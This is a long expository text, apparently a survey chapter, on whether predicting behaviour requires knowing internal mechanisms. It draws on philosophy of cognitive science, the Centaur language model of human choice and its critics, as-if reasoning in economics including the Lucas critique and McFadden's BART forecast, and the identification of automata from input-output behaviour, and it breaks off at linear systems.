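Skinner never answered Chomsky at length. Kenneth MacCorquodale did in 1970, and argued that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of doctrines, some of which belonged to other behaviourists. He read *Verbal Behavior* as proposing that the laws already found in the laboratory also cover speech, which only experiments could disprove. Behaviourists could add that remarks are hard to predict because we don't know enough about the speaker's history. This is a fair defence of the book as a hypothesis, but anyone who makes it concedes Chomsky's main practical point, that nobody could use the hypothesis to predict what a person would say.

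### Predicting from beliefs and desires

People predict one another quite well without laboratory laws or neuroscience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called their method the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts from a system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. Someone playing against a chess computer can usually do no better than to take the intentional stance and expect the program to find the strongest reply.

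In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone, hears that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. From what the couple believe and want, a listener can predict that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who could compute the path of every particle would make the same prediction with far more computation, and might not notice that the husband would have arrived with wine by another route if the main road had been closed. Dennett thought the patterns the listener uses are real. For him, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it, whatever the brain contains.

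The method depends on assuming that people are rational. When someone acts oddly, the predictor can attribute a false belief or a strange desire to them, and enough of these attributions will fit any behaviour after the fact. An attribution is therefore informative only if it also predicts other actions. When people repeatedly make the same mistake, such as misjudging probabilities, the predictor has to learn something about how their thinking works.

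### Whether a psychological model needs neural parts

Cognitive psychologists try to describe how the mind works inside. *Artificial cognition* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) traces this approach to 1868, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used response times to distinguish stages of mental processing. Cognitive models have inner parts, such as a memory store or a weight on each feature of an object, but psychologists usually test them against behaviour alone. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model explains anything before someone has found its parts in the brain.

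David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model in cognitive or systems neuroscience explains behaviour only if it maps onto the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Under this requirement, which they called model-to-mechanism mapping, the model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components. The mapping may be partial and idealised. A model without one can still describe or predict behaviour.

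Their test case was a model of finger coordination that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. A person can wag both index fingers in mirror image, inwards and outwards together, or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If the person starts in parallel and gradually speeds up, the fingers suddenly switch to the mirror pattern. They do not switch back when the pace drops. The model has one variable, the phase difference φ between the fingers, which is 0 for the mirror pattern and π for the parallel one:

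dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

The ratio b/a falls as the pace rises. Near φ = π, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 4b − a, so the parallel pattern is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. The mirror pattern is stable at any pace. The equation also predicts that recovery from a disturbance slows as the switch approaches. With a = 1, the recovery rate is 3 when b = 1 but only 0.2 when b = 0.3, so a nudged finger takes 15 times as long to return to the pattern. Kelso and his colleagues later found both this slowing and larger fluctuations just before the switch.

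Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein regarded models like this as full explanations, because a law covers the behaviour, predicts new effects and shows what would happen at another pace, without referring to representations or neural parts. Kaplan and Craver answered that the equation describes the switch very well but does not explain why the nervous system produces it. A 1990 experiment gives Chemero and Silberstein some support. Richard Schmidt and colleagues had pairs of people swing their legs while watching each other, and found the same kind of switch. No nerves connect two people, so an account of the circuits that link one person's hands could not explain why the pattern is so general. It could still explain why one person's fingers switch at a particular pace, whereas the equation has to take that pace from measurements.

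Daniel Weiskopf defended a larger class of models in 2011. He argued that a cognitive model can describe real causal structure even if its parts do not match separate parts of the brain, because one psychological component may be spread over many regions that also do other things. He judged a model by whether it supports correct predictions about interventions, for example on what a person attends to or remembers. Kaplan and Craver can reply that a spread-out part is still part of a mechanism. That reply would bring their position closer to his, because a mapping that allows any distributed pattern to count as a component excludes fairly little.

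In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) describe a good cognitive model as one that reproduces a system's behaviour and whose structure reflects causes in the system closely enough to guide interventions on it. This seems the right standard for anyone who wants to change the system, but a model of how people wag their fingers can be useful even if it only reproduces the behaviour.

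### Choosing prediction over explanation

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in 2017 that psychologists had focused on explaining behaviour and neglected predicting it, so that much of the field had intricate theories of mental mechanisms but little ability to forecast what anyone would do. Researchers usually reported how well a model fitted the data they had used to build it, which can be badly misleading. If a psychologist uses 20 unrelated random measurements to "predict" a trait in 41 people, an ordinary regression will on average appear to explain half of the variance (20/40), but it will explain none of the variance in a new sample.

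Yarkoni and Westfall recommended methods from machine learning: larger samples, penalties on complexity, and tests on data the model has not seen. They also pointed out that explanation and prediction can conflict. With little data, a simple model known to be wrong may predict better than a correct one, because noise distorts the correct model's many estimated constants. They hoped that researchers who put prediction first would also understand more in the end. A model called Centaur has since become the main test of that hope.

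### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on records of human choices. The records came from 160 psychological experiments, rewritten as text, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices on tasks such as gambling, memory and categorisation. The training adjusted a set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

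The researchers kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for established models designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

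The team then tried experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The results are good evidence that Centaur learned more than the habits of particular participants. The comparison with specialised models is less decisive. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note that psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately, whereas this test used one set of constants for everybody. In the three-option task, the specialised model also used constants from a two-option task.

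Namazova and colleagues raise a more serious problem about what the scores measure. Predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than producing a whole sequence. If a person chooses option 1 for 55 trials and, after the better option has changed, option 2 for the remaining 45, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the rule runs on its own choices, it never switches. When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own earlier choices in a similar task, on some runs it never adapted after the rewards reversed. Llama, which had predicted less well, behaved more like the simple learning model that had generated the test data. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better at both prediction and simulation.

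Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and reported better results. In the horizon task, where people choose between two options with few or many choices left, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. Centaur also showed a humanlike tendency to explore. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect that having more choices left has on people. The two teams used different measures, and a model can earn a humanlike total without choosing as people do from trial to trial.

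### Whether Centaur explains human behaviour

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues objected in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and that basic limits on human cognition do not constrain Centaur. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that Bowers found Centaur could recall 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and could give a reaction time of one millisecond.

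In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur's success tells us little about why people forget, because it lacks the limits that a theory of memory sets. Such a theory rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to retrieve as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict data with that pattern as easily as real data. They call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. They also point out that many participants saw pictures or timed signals, while Centaur read descriptions, and that nobody had given people the text versions for comparison.

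A critique published in *National Science Open* in January 2026 tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. Neuroscience News reports that when the researchers told it to choose option A, it kept giving the answers that would have been correct in the original task. A person would choose A. This is a failure of prediction as well as explanation, and it appears only when someone changes a part of the input that had always accompanied the same pattern of answers. Live Science reported no response from Centaur's developers to the critique.

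In their preprint, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a unified model of cognition, according to Orr and colleagues. Their published article claims less and leaves translating the model into a unified theory to future research. It also contains what amounts to an answer to the charge that prediction yields no insight. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

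The researchers then found that in every choice Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the fit improved to 71.7. The new model is a short, readable equation. They scored it on the same participants whose choices had suggested the change, so it still needs a test on new people. But they did learn from the black box that their first explanation had left out something predictable, and roughly what it was.

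*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using models like Centaur as simulated participants to try out experiments, provided that researchers keep checking the models against new human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's proponents assume functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, without defending it. Even if functionalism is true, matching people's choices does not show that Centaur has the same mental states, because a state's role includes its relations to other inner states, and those relations could differ in Centaur.

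## As-if models in economics and predictions under a new policy

Many economists model people as if they weighed up every option and picked the best, without claiming that anyone really does this. They test these models against what people buy and how prices move. But governments also ask economists about policies that nobody has tried, and a pattern in past behaviour may not hold under a new policy.

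### Friedman's as-if argument

Critics had long complained that economic theory was unrealistic because it treated people as selfish and able to calculate their own pleasures instantly. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things they want to explain, compared with its rivals, and not by whether its assumptions are accurate descriptions. He argued that a useful theory explains a lot with a little, so it has to leave out most of what is true.

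One of Friedman's examples was an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots well by assuming he knows the relevant formulas, measures the angles by eye and calculates at great speed. Friedman didn't believe players do this. In the passage, which Evonomics quotes, he trusted the hypothesis because players who couldn't somehow get much the same result would not be experts.

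In another example, Friedman hypothesised that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought as much sunlight as it could get, given where its neighbours are, and as if it knew the laws of light and could move at once to any free position. This predicts that leaves will be denser on the sunnier side of the tree, and they generally are. Leaves do not seek anything, and the pattern arises because they grow better where there is more light, but Friedman thought the hypothesis was still good for predicting where leaves will be.

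He made the same argument about firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises its expected profit as if its managers knew all its costs and how much they could sell at every price. Managers rarely know this. But firms whose decisions are far from the profitable ones tend to lose money and close, whatever their managers were thinking, so the surviving firms should behave roughly as the theory predicts.

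### Objections from Samuelson and Simon

Paul Samuelson and Herbert Simon criticised this argument in 1963. Samuelson argued that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, so if an assumption is false, at least one consequence is false too. An economist who wants to keep only the true consequences should therefore treat the false part as a defect and look for the smaller theory that implies just the true ones. For example, if leaves could move instantly, they would rearrange themselves within seconds when somebody turned a potted tree around. They do not, so Samuelson would drop the assumption of instant movement and keep whatever correctly predicts the pattern that leaves form slowly.

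Simon separated three claims about firms: that owners want the greatest profit, that they can work out how to get it, and that firms operate where profit is greatest. Friedman defended the last claim while allowing that the other two might be false. Simon pointed out that nobody had directly observed firms maximizing profit either. Economists inferred it from market prices, which other assumptions about firms might explain equally well. Simon wanted economists to study how people in firms make decisions and to base their theories on that. He proposed that people search until they find an option that is good enough.

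Friedman can fairly reply to Samuelson that every model has some false consequences, so we should ask which ones matter for the purpose at hand. The simplest law of falling bodies assumes a vacuum, but a physicist can still use it for a steel ball dropped from a roof, though not for a feather. A theory that included air resistance would be truer but would barely change the forecast for the ball. Friedman accepted that a theory should come with an account of where it works, which people learn largely from experience.

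Experience covers only the conditions people have already met. Friedman's billiard player became an expert by practising on certain tables. If someone fits a slower cloth, a player who really calculated each shot would put the new friction into the formulas and play as well as before, but the expert will misjudge shots for a while. Competition between firms also takes time to work. Friedman's reasons for trusting the as-if hypothesis are practice and competition. Both are rough accounts of a mechanism, and they suggest that the hypothesis's predictions will be least reliable just after a change.

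### What consistent choices show

Samuelson had himself tried to remove psychology from economics in 1938, when he proposed deriving the theory of demand from people's choices alone. This approach is now called *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. The choices are consistent if these preferences never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

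Suppose that two shoppers each spend £12 a week on apples and loaves.

| | Week 1: apples £1, loaves £2 | Week 2: apples £2, loaves £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 apples, 3 loaves | 3 apples, 6 loaves |
| Ben | 2 apples, 5 loaves | 5 apples, 2 loaves |

Ann's choices are consistent. Her second basket would have cost £15 in week 1, and her first would have cost £15 in week 2, so she never turned down one basket for the other. Ben's choices are inconsistent. In week 1 he spent £12 on his first basket when he could have bought his second for £9. In week 2 he spent £12 on his second basket when he could have bought his first for £9. If he always prefers more food to less, no ranking of baskets fits both choices.

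In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that when a finite set of purchases contains no such circle, some *utility function* fits them all. A utility function gives every basket a number, and the buyer always picks the affordable basket with the highest number. One function that fits Ann's purchases is the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. With £12 in week 1, the highest product she can afford is 18, from 6 apples and 3 loaves.

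But Ann may never have multiplied anything. She would buy the same baskets if she habitually spent half her money on each good, without comparing baskets. The utility function summarises her choices without describing what goes on in her mind. Economists who use it this way avoid Skinner's complaint about inner causes, since they do not offer it as a cause.

Consistency alone also predicts rather little. Suppose apples and loaves both cost £1 in week 3. The multiplication formula predicts that Ann will buy six of each. The consistency condition only rules out spending the whole £12 on one good, so 11 apples and one loaf would satisfy it. Some tests are impossible to fail. If Ann had had £30 in week 2 and spent it all, no basket she bought could have contradicted her choice in week 1, because every such basket would have cost more than she had then. To predict more precisely, an economist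 has to assume a particular form for the utility function, and that assumption goes beyond the recorded choices.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas (1976) argued that economists could not safely use equations fitted to past data to compare new policies. The argument needs only a very small model economy. Suppose that output departs from its normal level only when inflation surprises people. Firms that see their prices rise faster than they expected mistake this for higher demand and produce more:

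output gap = b × (inflation − expected inflation).

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and b is 2. For many years inflation has averaged 2%, and people have come to expect 2%. In a year with 1% inflation, output is 2% below normal, and in a year with 3% it is 2% above. An economist who has no data on expectations compares output with inflation and finds

output gap = 2 × inflation − 4.

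This equation fits every past year perfectly, and it will predict next year's output too if policy stays the same. If the government raises average inflation to 5%, the equation predicts a gain of 2 × 5 − 4 = 6%. That would be correct if people kept expecting 2%, but once they expect 5%, the average gain is 2 × (5 − 5) = 0.

The slope of 2 was correct, but the constant did not hold under the new policy. The −4 was people's expected inflation of 2% multiplied by −2, so the constant becomes −10 once they expect 5%. How long the gain lasts depends on how people form expectations. If they expect last year's inflation to continue, output is 6% higher for one year and then returns to normal.

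Lucas argued that people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so an equation describing those decisions under one policy can change under another. According to Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), Lucas acknowledged that this idea was not entirely original. In the late 1960s, Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear once people expected the inflation. In the 1970s, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, which many economists took as confirmation. Keynesian economists disagreed and attributed much of what happened to other causes, such as the price of oil. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for the critique than is usually claimed, but the logic of the critique does not depend on it.

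Friedman based his forecast on what workers and employers would believe, which is an assumption about their inner states. This is compatible with his essay, since he could treat the beliefs as another as-if assumption. But someone who knew only the past relationship between inflation and unemployment would have had no reason to expect it to break down.

One response was to repair the existing equations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* set out a way to simulate a new policy in an existing model, assuming that people form their expectations rationally. It applied this method to versions of two models of the American economy, the St. Louis Federal Reserve model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model. Lucas and his followers wanted to go further by building models from people's preferences and firms' technology, which they expected to remain unchanged under a new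 policy. In Woodward's terms, these relationships would have to stay the same under the intervention.

Predicting choices under a new policy demands more of a utility function than revealed preference does. A utility function fitted to Ann's purchases describes what she bought, but those purchases don't guarantee that it will describe what she buys under a new tax or a rationing scheme. If she is really following a habit, the policy might change that habit. An economist who assumes the function will stay the same is therefore making a claim about Ann, though not necessarily about her brain.

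### How much structure a forecast needs

Jacob Marschak had made a more practical version of the point in 1953, arguing that how much an economist must know about the structure behind the data depends on the policy-maker's question. James Heckman later named this Marschak's maxim.

Marschak's example was a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. Suppose each unit costs £4 to make and the monopolist can sell Q units a week at a price of £(20 − Q). With a tax of £t per unit, the weekly profit is (20 − Q − 4 − t) × Q, which is greatest when Q = 8 − t/2. If the government has changed the tax many times, officials can plot sales against the tax and find this line without knowing the costs or demand. They can then predict that with a tax of £6, the monopolist will sell 5 units a week.

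If the tax has always been £2, the records show only sales of 7 units at £13. To predict the effect of a £6 tax, officials then have to find the cost and the demand curve separately. Suppose the government also plans to open the market to competitors, who push the price down to cost plus tax. At a tax of £6, the price will be £10 and sales will be 10 units. The line from the old data still gives 5, however many past years it fits. Officials need the demand curve and the cost to predict the new sales, but they still don't need to know how the monopolist's managers make decisions.

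Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, had to forecast use of the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) while it was still being built around San Francisco, so he had no records of anyone choosing it. He treated each way of getting to work as a set of features, such as cost, travel time and waiting time. He could estimate how much each feature mattered to people from their choices among existing options, and then use those estimates to score BART by its planned features.

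In his model, each traveller picks the option with the highest utility, which is the score V plus a random part for everything the survey missed. Under a convenient assumption about the random parts, the probability of choosing option i is

exp(Vᵢ) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + ...).

Suppose the car scores −1 and the bus −2. The formula gives 73% of trips to the car and 27% to the bus. If a train opens that also scores −2, the shares become 58% for the car and 21% each for the bus and the train.

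McFadden's account in Access Magazine describes surveys of travellers in 1972 and 1973, before the BART railway was running, and new interviews with the same people in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden* gives McFadden's forecast as 6.3% and the outcome as 6.2%. BART separately forecast 258,500 total passengers for 1975, but only 131,400 people rode (Access Magazine, 2016).

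McFadden later said that his team had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error. The formula also has a known weakness: in the example, the train takes the same proportion of car passengers as of bus passengers, whereas a train that closely resembles the bus would probably take most of its passengers from the bus. But even with a larger error, the forecast would have been much better than the official one. It could be accurate without anyone computing an exponential, but it required people's trade-offs between time and money to stay about the same when the train opened.

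### How complete economic theories are

It is hard to tell from a theory's error alone whether a better theory is possible. Different people value the same gamble differently, so any theory that makes one prediction for everybody will be wrong about many of them. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed to compare each theory with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

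completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. They filled it with the average answer for each gamble in one part of the data, then tested it on the rest. Like Ashby's protocol, the table contains no theory. It works only when the data include many answers for each gamble.

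The first test used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich about 50 gambles, each with two possible outcomes. For each one, the students gave the smallest certain payment they would prefer to the gamble. The naive rule predicted the gamble's average payout. Expected utility theory converts each amount of money into a utility, then averages the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, also distorts the probabilities.

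| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

With the constants that fitted these students best, prospect theory weights a 5% chance as if it were about 10%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 61%. Someone who knows only the prizes and the probabilities could avoid almost none of the error of 67.38. To do much better, researchers would need new information, such as how the same person answered other questions.

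The second test covered how people play a simple game the first time they see it. Each player picks one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. In one large set of games, a model in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead mispredicted about 49% of choices, compared with 41% for the lookup table and about 67% for random guessing. That makes the model 68% complete. In games where one action is clearly the best reply to an opponent who picks at random, the same model was 97% complete. A theory's completeness therefore depends partly on which prediction problems the experimenter chooses.

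For the third test, people typed strings of eight imaginary coin flips and tried to make them look random. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The better of two existing theories, which assumes that people switch too often between heads and tails, was only 14% complete. A table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips was 59% complete. The researchers therefore found substantial patterns in people's mistakes that the theories had missed, without having an explanation for what produced them.

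High completeness can be misleading, because if a theory could fit almost any behaviour, its fit to the actual behaviour is not evidence that it is relevant (Fudenberg and Liang, 2020). Fudenberg and Liang proposed a second measure, restrictiveness, based on how badly a theory fits artificial data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2023) used it in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* and found that some economic models with only a few adjustable constants are very flexible. Prospect theory, which had four such constants in the Zurich test, can approximate many possible patterns of answers to two-outcome gambles, so its 95% completeness is less impressive than it appears.

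### Predicting for new populations

A lookup table has no row for a gamble that nobody has tried, but more sophisticated learning algorithms can still make a prediction for it. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tests how good those predictions are. It collects the same kind of data, guaranteed payments that people would accept instead of a gamble, from 44 groups of people in 14 published papers. It compares expected utility and prospect theory with two black-box algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest sorts gambles into small groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicts each group's average answer, and averages over many such sortings. Kernel regression bases its prediction on the most similar gambles in the data.

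When the researchers fitted and tested the methods on different answers from the same group of people, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. They divided each error by the lowest error any method could reach when fitted directly to the second group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. For the middle 90% of pairs, the ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest, a black box, did far worse in the hardest cases. Even expected utility, the least accurate method within groups, had a worst-case error roughly half that of the black boxes.

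The black boxes had trouble with new gambles rather than with new people. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that asked people in different countries about essentially the same 27 gambles, and among these groups the errors of the black boxes and the theories were indistinguishable. In a later version of the paper, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) also arranged the data so that no gamble was used for both fitting and testing, and the theories' advantage grew.

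The researchers give a simple example of why. Suppose the only recorded answer is that someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree (one of the components of a random forest) trained on this answer alone predicts $3 for every gamble. It predicts $3 even for a gamble that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, although the worst possible prize is $10. Expected utility, fitted to the same answer, predicts about $10.90. It does better because it relates the value of a gamble to its prizes and probabilities, and that relationship also applies to gambles outside the data. Neural networks can fail in a similar way on inputs unlike their training data.

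This result gives Friedman some support, because expected utility and prospect theory can be useful on new gambles whether or not people carry out the calculations in them. It also counts against judging a theory only by its predictions on familiar cases, where the black boxes predicted better. Andrews and colleagues cite a similar finding about government payments to poor families that meet certain conditions. In new settings, models built on economic theory gave better policy recommendations than black-box methods did.

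The comparison covered only two common learning algorithms, which the researchers ran mostly with default settings. The gap narrowed when they fitted the methods to three groups at a time instead of one. Training an algorithm on a much wider range of gambles might close the gap, since fewer gambles would then be new to it.

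## What behaviour reveals about the internals

The purchases of Ann, the consistent shopper, fitted both a utility function and a simple habit, so an observer could not tell which had produced them. For some kinds of system, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much of the internals an observer can recover from behaviour alone. The simplest kind is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and its output depends on the state it is in.

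### Building states from histories

A box receives 0s and 1s, one at a time. It outputs 1 when the number of 1s received so far is divisible by three, and 0 otherwise. Before any input, that number is zero, so the box outputs 1.

An observer who can't see the box's states can still compare input histories. Two histories belong in the same group if their outputs match now and would keep matching whatever inputs came next. The histories 1 and 0100 belong together, since each contains a single 1. The histories 1 and 11 belong in different groups because, although both give an output of 0, adding another 1 leaves the output at 0 for the history 1 and changes it to 1 for the history 11.

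Every history falls into one of three groups, according to the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by three. These groups can serve as the states of a machine. If two histories have the same possible futures, they still do after the same extra input, so each input takes a whole group to a single group:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder 0 | 1 | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 |
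| Remainder 1 | 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
| Remainder 2 | 0 | Remainder 2 | Remainder 0 |

No machine with fewer than three states can produce this behaviour. With only two states, at least two of the input histories "nothing yet", 1 and 11 would leave the machine in the same state, so it would respond identically to all later input. But any two of these histories lead to different outputs, either at once or after one more 1.

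The smallest machine is also unique up to *isomorphism*, meaning that any two three-state machines with this behaviour differ at most in the names of their states. Each state in such a machine must correspond to exactly one group of histories, so pairing the states that share a group turns one machine's table into the other's.

Larger machines can behave in the same way. One with six states could count 1s modulo six and output 1 at zero and three. Another could store the remainder together with the most recent input, also using six states. The two are behaviourally equivalent but not isomorphic. No input-output test could reveal that the first tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even, or that the second stores the last input. Yet in both machines the states sort into three sets that follow the table above. Behaviour therefore fixes a minimum structure that every realisation must contain,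 but not what else a realisation contains.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result in the late 1950s. A finite machine can produce a given yes-or-no behaviour exactly when the histories fall into a finite number of groups, and the smallest such machine has one state per group. Some simple rules fail this condition, including one from the bracket experiment that accepted strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Each number of opening brackets needs a different number of closing ones to balance it, so there are infinitely many groups and no finite machine can apply the rule to strings of every length. Coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that draws on category theory, extends the same construction to many other kinds of system.

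Which machines count as equivalent depends on what the observer records. The computer scientist Robin Milner considered machines that accept the same sequences but make their choices at different moments. For example, two vending machines might both allow a coin followed by tea or a coin followed by coffee. After the coin, one leaves both buttons working, while the other picks at random which button will work. A customer who wants tea will notice the difference, but a list of permitted sequences doesn't show it. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) attributes this to the way the example is set up, since early automata theorists chose to study machines that answer only yes or no. If the outputs include which buttons work, ordinary automata theory distinguishes the two machines.

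### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a finite automaton by applying inputs and recording outputs. Without some limit on the machine's size, no finite test can identify it. Suppose someone tests the divisible-by-three box with every sequence of up to 1,000 inputs. Another machine could pass every test by matching the box for 1,000 inputs, then output 0 from then on. It would need a few thousand states, mostly to count the inputs.

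A bound on the number of states removes this difficulty. If a machine with n states and a machine with m states ever behave differently, they differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 2 inputs. So if the engineer knows that the box has no more than six states, he can check that it matches the three-state machine by testing the 128 sequences of seven inputs. If the box gives the right output at every step of each sequence, it will always give the right output. The engineer has to get the bound from somewhere other than the tests, perhaps from the size of the box or the cost of its parts.

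This check also assumes that the engineer can return the box to its starting state. Moore showed that an experimenter with one copy of a machine and no reset button may never find out which state it started in, even with a complete diagram. For example, a machine might have a lamp and two buttons, x and y, and start in state P, Q or R with the lamp off. Pressing x lights the lamp if the machine is in P, and otherwise leaves the lamp off and puts the machine in R. Pressing y lights the lamp if the machine is in Q, and otherwise does the same. If the experimenter presses x first and the lamp stays off, the machine is now in R, and no later test can show whether it started in Q or R. If the experimenter presses y first and the lamp stays off, no later test can show whether it started in P or R. With two identical copies, the experimenter could identify the starting state by pressing x on one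 and y on the other.

Even with a reset button and a known bound on the number of states, testing can take far too long. A combination lock with a six-digit code needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, and it outputs 0 until the whole code has been entered. There are a million possible codes, so someone trying them in a random order needs about half a million attempts on average. Until they find the right one, the lock behaves exactly like a dummy keypad that never opens anything. A seventh digit adds only one state but makes the search ten times as long. Someone who can take off the cover and read the code doesn't need to search.

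### Angluin's L* algorithm

The lock is hard to identify because almost every test gives the same result. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a learner can avoid the search if a teacher answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks for the output after a particular sequence. An equivalence query proposes a whole machine, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a sequence for which the machine's output is wrong. Angluin's algorithm, L*, uses the answers to find the smallest correct machine.

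The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the system's output after that history followed by that continuation. The following example uses the divisible-by-three box.

1. The learner starts with the empty history, where the output is 1. An input of 0 leaves the output at 1, while an input of 1 changes it to 0. No row has an output of 0 yet, so the learner adds the history 1 as a row.
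2. After the history 1, a further 0 or a further 1 both give 0. Each one-step extension now matches an existing row, so the learner can propose a machine. It has two states and outputs 1 until the first 1 arrives, then 0 for ever.
3. The teacher rejects this machine and gives the counterexample 111, after which the box outputs 1. The learner adds 111 and its beginnings as rows.
4. The rows for 1 and 11 look the same, since both have an output of 0. But one more 1 gives 0 after the first and 1 after the second. The learner adds "then 1" as a column, which separates them.

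| History | Output now | Output after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

The table now has three kinds of row, and every one-step extension matches one of them. The learner proposes the three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it.

The columns sample the possible futures in the Myhill-Nerode construction. The learner doesn't have to check every future, because a few well-chosen columns are enough to tell the groups apart. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes a later version whose running time is polynomial in the size of the smallest machine and grows only with the logarithm of the longest counterexample's length.

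This doesn't contradict the result for the lock, because the teacher supplies the code that the learner would otherwise have to search for. The learner would first propose a keypad that never opens, and the teacher can correct this only by giving a sequence that opens the lock. An engineer with a real box usually has no such teacher and runs random tests instead. A thousand random six-digit codes have a 0.1% chance of including the right one, so the engineer will very probably accept the wrong machine. But that machine will be wrong only on sequences that random testing rarely produces, which may be good enough if the inputs people enter will be much like the random tests.

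The method also depends on a match between states and groups of histories. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* identifies this dependence as an obstacle to extending L* to systems that run for ever. Suppose a light must come on infinitely often. No finite history affects whether that will happen, so all histories fall into one group. But the standard kind of automaton that checks this requirement needs two states, one for when the light is on and one for when it is off.

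### Linear systems

Engineers often model a system's internal state as a list of numbers, such as temperatures or speeds. In a linear system, these numbers change at each step by a fixed rule:

next x = A·x + B·u, and y = C·x.

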